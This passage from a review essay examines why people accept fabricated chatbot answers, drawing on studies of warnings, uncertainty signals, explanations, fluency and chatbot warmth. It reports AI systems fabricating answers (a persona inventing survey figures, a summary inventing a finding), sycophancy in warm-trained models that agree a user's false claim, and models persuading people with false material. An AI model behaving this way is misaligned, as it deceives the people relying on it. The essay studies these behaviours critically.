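A correct decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The general warning cuts overreliance from 60% to 44%, but *d′* hardly changes. Users become warier without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a paper that reported only overreliance would make the warning look more successful than it is. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the warning makes users reject far more additional right answers than wrong ones, and correct decisions fall by about seven percentage points. When the AI is right half the time, the warning helps a little. It breaks even when the AI is right about 62% of the time.

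That arithmetic treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which they often aren't. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the warning helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but not for a film recommendation. The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of rejecting wrong answers, because a user who rejects one usually still doesn't know the right answer. Unanswerable questions are an exception, since rejecting the fabricated answer leaves the user with the correct conclusion.

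Bad News, a browser game played by more than a million people, teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them spread it. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later re-analysis, which found in all but two cases that players had become readier to call headlines false without getting better at telling true from false. In one of the exceptions, the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones were famous stories. The other used different headlines before and after the game, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated that test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them, participants did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones. Some other recent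 studies did find improvements, mostly very small.

People who already have their own answer can rely on AI too little. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those pooled rates give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means poor discernment and a strong tendency to reject. People got about 14% of all cases wrong by refusing right advice and about 3% wrong by taking wrong advice, which shows that overreliance isn't always the larger problem. These were mostly yes-or-no judgements made with specialized classifiers, so the result may not carry over to someone who asks a chatbot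 because they have no idea of the answer.

Of the 18 studies in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, only the one by Pak and colleagues on polite chatbots has discernment and readiness to reject as its listed outcomes. For most guardrails, the reader has to find *H* and *F* separately and calculate those two measures from them.

### Calibrated trust and its limits

The usual goal in this field is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the system can do. The idea comes from a 2004 paper by Lee and See on automation, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies it to chatbots. Too much trust, called overtrust, leads people to accept fabricated answers, while too little, called undertrust, leads them to pass up good ones.

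Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with fabricated chatbot answers. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the context, as did one participant who trusted a chatbot fully "if it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% when it mattered. But only 11% described doing this, and the survey didn't measure how accurate the chatbot was for each person, so it can't show whether anyone's trust came closer to matching that accuracy.

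Even a user whose trust perfectly matches a system's overall accuracy may be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and accepts 90% of its answers, chosen at random. The user's *d′* is zero, and only 82% of the decisions are correct. Accepting every answer would give 90%, which is also higher than the result for any of the three groups in the invented example.

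Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right, because a user has to decide before knowing that. Their standard is how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow the AI when it disagrees with the person's own judgement. They split a user's losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely and those from following it on the wrong occasions, a division that closely resembles the one between *c* and *d′*. By this reasoning, the users in the example who get no warning rely too little on an AI that is right 90% of the time, even though they accept 60% of its errors. Most experiments use a simpler definition and count every accepted error as overreliance.

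What would help such users is information about which answers to doubt. That is the case for uncertainty signals.

### The argument for uncertainty signals

The harm a guardrail is meant to reduce can be written as a product:

false answers accepted = error rate × acceptance of errors

The result is a share of all answers. For the Linda and Mark experiment, it is 52% × 57%, or about 30% of participants. A system that declines to answer when it lacks data lowers the error rate. Warnings, signals and sources are meant to lower *F*. In the invented example, where 10% of answers contain errors, the warning reduces accepted false answers from 6% to 4.4% of all answers. Halving the error rate instead would reduce them to 3% if users stayed equally careful. If users became less careful as errors grew rarer, and *F* rose to 0.90, the figure would be 4.5%.

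An uncertainty signal lowers *F* without a matching loss of right answers only if several conditions all hold, and each can fail independently.

1. **The system's uncertainty tracks its errors.** Wrong answers have to be more common where the system's confidence is low. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, since a system that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in finding the errors. The premise fails if wrong answers are as common among high-confidence answers as among low-confidence ones. It can also fail because the system is confident about the wrong thing. Linda's 72% may deserve high confidence as a survey figure and none as an answer to the question.

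2. **The interface conveys that uncertainty faithfully.** Evidence against this would be logs in which the same wording appears whether the system's internal confidence is 55% or 95%. Overuse is a likely cause. Biswas and Lin found uncertain wording in 62% of the replies from the chatbot Grok. Unless at least 31% of Grok's replies were wrong, most of those hedges were attached to correct answers.

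3. **Users notice the signal and understand it.** A test could refute this by asking people afterwards what the signal said and what it meant. Behaviour gives a weaker indication. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, hedged replies went with a small rise, of about 10%, in the odds that a user would ask for support instead of carrying on. People may have doubted more than they typed, or the hedged replies may have concerned harder questions, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes the premise.

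4. **Users then reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones.** If *F* and *H* fall together and *d′* stays flat, the signal has worked only as a general warning. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, but they cite a single study for it. A rise in *d′* isn't enough either. If a signal moved *H* from 0.90 to 0.85 and *F* from 0.60 to 0.40, discernment would improve from 1.03 to 1.29. Yet with an AI that is right 90% of the time, correct decisions would still fall, from 85% to between 82% and 83%, because there are so many more right answers to lose.

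5. **The gain exceeds the cost in effort and usefulness.** Evidence against this would be users who avoid more errors but take so long, or abandon the tool so often, that they end up worse off. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured some of the cost. Their system took about 90 seconds on average to respond to a question, and participants rated its usability at 4.48, compared with 5.05 for the plain links. Whether a price like that is worth paying depends on what a wrong answer would cost. In health, where a mistake can be serious, researchers also find it hard to score whether people relied on the AI appropriately. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) therefore asks people how confident they are in judging when to rely on a chatbot. That confidence could rise without any improvement in the judgement itself.

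## Why fabricated answers seem right

Unless an interface shows which answers to doubt, users have to judge an answer by how it reads and by what they already know. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarize a paper Illingworth had co-written about poetry and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. In fact, the paper analysed poems from workshops with two community groups and had nothing to do with memory. The summary was well written and as confident in tone as an abstract, and Illingworth thinks the precise figure made it seem checked. With anyone else's paper, Illingworth could not have told from the summary alone that the finding was invented.

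### Fluent wording

Fluent wording could make a false answer convincing in two ways. Smooth text may give readers no reason to stop and question it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) raise this possibility in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, though their experiments don't test it separately. Readers may also treat good prose as evidence that the writer knows the subject. A person who explains a subject clearly usually knows something about it, but a language model writes just as smoothly about a question that wasn't in the survey. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) compares the ways people judge more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for these methods.

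Researchers at Radboud University tested how fluency affects credibility by having people read a chatbot conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot's replies were either fluent or curt, and either correct or fabricated. The readers had all passed a quiz on the subject, so they were better placed than most to catch mistakes. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, the readers found the chatbot just as credible when it was fluent but wrong as when it was curt but correct.

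The two chatbots probably got equal scores because at least some readers noticed the errors and marked down the chatbot that made them, while its fluent wording raised its score by about as much. If readers had noticed nothing wrong, the scores would have been equal only if fluency made no difference either. This reasoning assumes that wording and accuracy affect ratings separately.

The participants were also reading someone else's conversation. They hadn't asked the question and didn't need the answer, which could have made them less attentive, or more critical because they had no stake in the reply. Their credibility ratings also measured how much they trusted an answer, not whether they would rely on it.

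### Specific detail, length and a confident tone

A specific figure is persuasive because people can rarely give one when they don't know the answer. Someone guessing about Linda's group would probably say "most of them", whereas "72%" suggests that somebody counted. A language model can produce either answer equally easily. Detail that fits the user's question may add to the effect. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls chatbot answers "hyper-specific to your particular question" in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

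The best evidence on how detail affects belief comes from deliberate persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions, neither direction was consistently more persuasive, and participants rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. Costello and colleagues cite earlier findings that models persuade by supplying large amounts of relevant evidence. Their own results fit this, because telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. The models apparently relied heavily on false material to persuade people, although the instruction may also have made them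 argue less forcefully.

In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to check claims about climate. Participants found answers with richer content more credible, but differences between participants, such as age and acceptance of the scientific consensus, mattered more. Wang did not assign people to richer or poorer answers, so the richer ones may have seemed more credible because they were better.

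These findings don't separate the effect of detail from the effect of length, since answers with more evidence are usually longer. Steyvers and colleagues tested length more directly, but their work belongs with the evidence on confidence wording.

A confident tone may persuade people because speakers who sound sure and turn out to be wrong tend to lose credibility, so a speaker's certainty usually carries some information. A chatbot, however, can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Confidence doesn't always persuade people, though. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations. Warmth can also matter. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm.

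### The effect of having any answer at all

People who would otherwise write "I don't know" may also accept a false answer simply because one is available. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

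In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance, and the rates were 44% and 3%. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. Participants were randomly assigned, so the AI group would presumably have done about as well as the others without it. The advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers they gave by about two-thirds.

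In one of the experiments, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now do in search engines. The table shows that experiment's results as shares of all questions. Each share of wrong answers is 100% minus the published figures for the other two outcomes.

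| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI advice shown, no payment | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI advice shown, payment for accuracy | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Without payment, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points correspond to a drop in people declining to answer, and the other 20 to a drop in right answers. A study that forced everyone to choose an answer would have missed the drop in declining.

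Payment helped, but not much. In the two experiments where people had to request the advice, those playing for money requested it less often, for example 4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments detected this. At the rates in the table, the average person would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues call these incentives modest, but the basic fee for taking part was only £0.30.

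People accepted wrong answers even though the researchers had told the model to answer briefly, which weakens the case for short replies as a guardrail. The study cannot show how much the wording mattered, because it didn't test the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant prose, or from a human stranger. Any suggested answer might have had a similar effect.

### Attached explanations

An explanation could help users spot a bad step in the reasoning. It could also persuade them of a wrong answer, because a model can write a plausible justification for one as easily as for a right answer. Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

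Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answer, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

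The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the raw text that the model DeepSeek R1 generated while working towards its answer. A third saw a summary of that text, similar to what commercial chatbots show. The other two groups saw an explanation that a second model wrote afterwards, which argued only for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other. The table gives the results, along with *d′*, the measure of discernment introduced earlier, calculated here from the published rates.

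| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (*d′*) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 60.4% |

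Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full trace made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers no more often and accepted many more right ones.

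The paper's main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but in their results every type of explanation lowered it. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, for people who saw both sides. The researchers attribute the high figure for the group without explanations to participants' limited knowledge.

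People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, which would make this the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But all of these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, a gap in *d′* as large as the one between the best and worst groups would arise by chance about one time in nine. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. It is safer to conclude that no explanation helped very much, since even in the best groups people were right about 60% of the time, and random guessing would get 50%.

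Participants' ratings were a poor measure of the explanations' value. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but the share they judged correctly was lower when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

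Exam problems also differ from unanswerable questions because they have answers, and the AI's errors were mistakes in working out those answers. An argument against Linda's reply would have helped only if it had pointed out the missing survey question.

### The knowledge needed to object

All of these features matter less to someone who already knows the answer. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues said how familiar they were with each problem before seeing the AI's answer. Among those who got no explanation, people who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time did so 47.4% of the time, about the same as the 46.7% for people who said they could not solve it.

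That middle group was much more accurate, at 64.0%, when shown arguments for and against. For people who could not solve the problem, accuracy was slightly higher with the full trace, at 58.9% compared with 56.7%. Among people who knew the answer, every type of explanation was associated with lower accuracy than no explanation. Explanations may have led these people to doubt what they knew, but some of these percentages match 8 or 10 out of 13, so the groups may have been tiny.

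To catch a fabricated answer, people also have to recognize when they know too little to judge it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions without AI. They were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, but their average confidence was 64.3%. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, which exaggerates the gap. Still, fabricated answers are most likely to go unnoticed on questions like these, where users know little but feel fairly sure.

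Users who know the right answer may still accept a fabricated one if they are unsure of it. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study gave up many right answers about films after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Someone who vaguely remembers a turtle's colour has little reason to trust that memory over a definite statement from a machine that seems to have information on everything.

Because the question was unanswerable, the user needed to know what was in the survey to recognize that Linda's reply was fabricated. Knowing a lot about how Americans view AI wouldn't have helped, and might have made the reply more convincing, because its figures were plausible. Most people who question a chatbot about a dataset do so because they haven't read it.

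### When accepting by default is reasonable

Accepting a fluent answer without checking isn't necessarily careless. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves say that following AI advice is usually rational, because the advice is usually good. Checking takes time, and someone who checked everything would lose most of the benefit of asking. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

chance the answer is wrong × share of errors the check would catch × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

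Illingworth asks for the original source of every claim and estimates that this takes about two minutes. Suppose such a check catches 80% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking is worth the time only when accepting a wrong answer would waste more than 50 minutes or do equivalent harm. Few questions about films have stakes that high. If half the answers are wrong, the threshold drops to five minutes.

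This reasoning also applies to the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people who accepted it weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people had reason to believe when they chose, the same standard Guo and colleagues use for reliance. The participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others. Someone used to such models might reasonably expect good advice. With equal rewards and penalties, anyone more than 50% sure can expect to gain by answering. People with AI advice who were playing for money had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them were right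 to answer, given what they believed.

The payment results suggest, though, that belief in the advice only partly explains the wrong answers. The advice was equally bad with and without money at stake, but in the last experiment payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the advice, from 7% to 14%. Some participants evidently had doubts, or memories of their own, that they didn't bother to use until they were paid for accuracy. Nobody has yet run the same test with an AI that is usually right, which would show whether people decline more often on the kinds of question where it tends to fail.

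Trusting a chatbot because of its general record is least justified when that record is a poor guide to the question at hand. A chatbot may be right 95% of the time overall, but any substantive answer it gives to an unanswerable question is unsupported. Since the fabricated answer reads like the others, the user has no cue that the general error rate doesn't apply.

Users can also misjudge the general error rate, because they learn only from the errors they notice. If 10 of a chatbot's last 100 answers were wrong and the user caught two, the chatbot would seem to be wrong 2% of the time. The user would then think the same two-minute check worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than 125 minutes, although the correct threshold is 25. Convincing errors are the hardest to notice, so the more convincing a system's fabricated answers are, the more its users will overestimate its accuracy.

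Accepting an answer is also hard to defend when a mistake would be serious or would harm someone else. In the role that Linda's users played, a wrong answer would have misrepresented their company's customers, and they could have ticked "No answer" without penalty.

Linda's users had no practical way to estimate how likely her reply was to be wrong, which excuses them but not the developers. The developers had the whole questionnaire, so they could have tested how often the persona answered questions that weren't on it.

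## How a chatbot's personality changes what users accept

The personality developers give a chatbot can lead people to accept more false answers in two ways. It can make users more willing to accept the model's errors, or it can make the model produce more errors. The number of errors accepted is the number produced multiplied by the share users accept, so the two effects would compound. Researchers have mostly studied them separately. In this section, "persona" means an assistant's personality, not a character like Linda who represents a group.

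### Warmth, human-likeness and competence

Warmth is the impression that a chatbot is friendly and well-meaning. Human-likeness is the impression that it has something like a person's mind or feelings. Competence is the impression that it knows its subject, which can come from good answers or just from a claim, such as the title of doctor. Pak and colleagues varied their chatbot's politeness, which is a separate choice from warmth because a reply can be polite and still distant.

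A chatbot's warmth and competence affect people's ratings differently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, average age 21, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, varying the two separately. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, and competence had no detectable effect on them.

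Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came between the minimal and medium levels. People tend to find ordinary chatbots fairly warm, so making them friendlier may add little trust. The other 57 participants used a chatbot that varied in empathy. They trusted it about half a point more when it seemed to understand their feelings, but no more when it seemed to share them.

Kadambi and colleagues collected ratings but did not test whether anyone accepted a false answer. Their competence instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so participants may have trusted the chatbot more because its answers were better. Testing the effect of claimed competence would require giving people identical answers from a chatbot that claims expertise and one that doesn't.

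### Six questions for a warm or neutral chatbot

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues varied a chatbot's personality but kept its answers the same. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answer to each. Three answers were right and three were wrong. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot named either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The rest got the same answers rewritten with an opening "Amazing question!", emojis, emotional words and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

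One question was unanswerable because it asked which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, and no firm had. The chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. Participants felt less confident about this question than about any other, but the researchers don't report the effect of warmth on this question separately.

Across the six questions, the odds of people choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9 times, calculated from the published estimate). The paper doesn't give the raw percentages for each style, but for someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers, doubled odds would mean accepting about two-thirds.

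Warmth more likely made people readier to agree with whatever the chatbot said, not just with its wrong answers. It multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.05 when the chatbot was wrong and by 1.93 when it was right. Yazan and colleagues present the effect as specific to wrong answers because the result for right answers fell just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057), but the two estimates are almost the same size. A general increase in agreement would lower *c*, the readiness to reject, and leave discernment about the same.

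Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This may be partly because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy.

The effect of warmth on agreement needs replication. The paper includes warmth in nine statistical models, and its effect is statistically significant only in the model of agreement, although the researchers had predicted that result. The models also adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants rated both after seeing the chatbot's answers, so if its tone influenced those ratings, the adjustment could distort the estimated effect of warmth.

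Few participants seemed aware of the chatbot's tone. Only seven mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the answers, and four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor."

### Who checked, and whether it helped

Participants could use any source they liked. A button opened Google results, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited, so the study didn't rely on their memory of what they had looked up. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension.

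Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary web page for every question and 63 visited none at all. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and its warmth made no detectable difference either. They visited ordinary web pages more often when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

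People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources but more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Participants reported their trust after the task, though, so catching errors by checking may have lowered it. The table shows how each kind of checking related to trust and to accuracy across all the questions.

| Source consulted | Use by people with more trust in chatbots | Link with accuracy |
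|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot, with further messages | More likely | Higher with more messages |
| Other AI tools and AI search summaries | Less likely | Higher with more visits |
| Ordinary web pages | Much less likely | None detected |

Yazan and colleagues suggest on this basis that checking with another AI tool can be a good strategy, but their more detailed results make that doubtful. People who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more than usual. The link therefore seems to reflect differences between people rather than a benefit of the extra checks. It was also clear only when the chatbot's first answer was right, so consulting a second AI tool may have reassured people about correct answers without doing much to help them spot wrong ones.

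People who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" tended to be more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were no more likely to check its answers. They may have judged the evidence better once they had it.

### A later experiment in which warmth backfired

The same researchers then ran a larger experiment in which warmth made an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget before and after talking to an assistant that argued against the experts.

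The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. It was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and for half of the participants it explained the arguments using analogies from their own work, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant without these analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only the analogies made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The warm assistant that used the analogies was about as persuasive as the neutral one that didn't.

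Neither warmth nor tailoring, however, had a detectable effect on people's decisions or their trust in the assistant. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The experts and the assistant offered only opinions about a made-up project, so the experiment measured deference to an AI rather than acceptance of false answers.

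Both experiments used praise and emojis to make the chatbot warm, so that method is unlikely to explain their conflicting results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. In the earlier study, people looking for a fact often found sources that disagreed, and a friendly tone may have swayed them toward the chatbot's answer. In the later study, participants judged a public budget, where emojis could make an adviser look less serious. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

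The studies also used different measures. Their clearest disagreement is about confidence in the experts, for which the earlier study had no equivalent measure. On people's actual choices, one experiment found an effect that could be small and the other found none, so the results barely conflict. Both experiments also compared a warm assistant with a neutral one that participants already found fairly warm, rating it 4.78 in one and 4.49 in the other on seven-point scales. A comparison with a cold assistant might have given a different result.

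Earlier findings are mixed as well. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots but did lower the risk they perceived, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was worse. They also cite evidence that people forgive a chatbot's errors more readily when it seems more human. People can only forgive errors they notice, so that result is weak evidence about errors they miss.

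### Retraining models to be warm

Both experiments that compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one kept the answers or arguments the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth changes the answers. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o, by training them further on this small set of examples.

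The researchers gave the original and warm models the same questions from four tests, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. Training the models to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

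The gap grew when users expressed sadness or suggested a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals' in the first case and 11 points higher in the second. In one example, a user who was feeling down said that the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are false. A question with a false premise can lead to the same error, although these tests did not focus on unanswerable questions.

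One possible cause is that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing may have learned to associate warm language with accommodating answers, so training it to produce more of one also produces more of the other.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 7.0 points higher. Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

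In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than those of the originals. The researchers conclude that warmth, rather than retraining itself, probably made the warm models less reliable. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), ran this check on only two models.

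### Warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that a model can get worse simply because its new training examples don't resemble the test questions. To check this, they built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and retrained three models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. If warmth caused the decline, the warm versions should have done clearly worse.

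Mostly they didn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that both teams used. Each cell gives the model's scores before retraining, after retraining on the original replies, and after retraining on warm ones.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
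| Medicine (MedQA) | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Retraining lowered every score, whichever replies the researchers used. On average across the nine comparisons, the warm versions scored within half a point of the versions trained on the original replies.

This objection is serious because Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the original replies. Their cold models show that retraining on these conversations doesn't have to cause harm. But cold rewriting may itself improve accuracy, since short, direct replies suit factual questions, and one of the three cold models did improve slightly. If so, the gap between the warm and cold models would overstate the damage from warmth. The two teams also used different models and very different amounts of data. Training the same models on warm, original and cold replies would show how much each kind of reply affects accuracy.

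Some results from Shi and colleagues still suggest that warmth can make a model less accurate. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, without retraining it, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, so unfamiliar training data can't explain the drop. Given the same instruction, Llama did much better at mathematics but scored only half as well on medical reasoning.

The researchers also built a smaller training set that resembled the tests more closely. One version had only warm replies, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user pushed a false view, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The uniformly warm models lost little factual accuracy, but they did worse on a test of whether a model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it states without pressure. They scored 27%, 22% and 55%, compared with 42%, 51%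 and 62% for the models whose tone varied. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest gap could be chance. Still, the results suggest that warmth does the most harm where an honest answer would disappoint or contradict the user.

Neither team had people talk to the retrained models, so the combined effect of more errors and greater acceptance of them is unknown. In a hypothetical example, a neutral chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong and users accept half of those errors, or 10 false answers in every 100. If warmth added 7.4 points to the error rate and doubled the odds of accepting an error, users would accept about 18. With either change alone, they would accept between 13 and 14.

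### Personas meant to protect users

A personality could also encourage checking. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) tested this at Delft University of Technology with 57 people and a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. A friendly search assistant used informal language, emojis and humour, while a scientific one used statistics and technical terms. Both gave the same information, including one error, and each reply linked to two accurate pages. The researchers expected people to check the scientific assistant less because it would seem so sure of itself.

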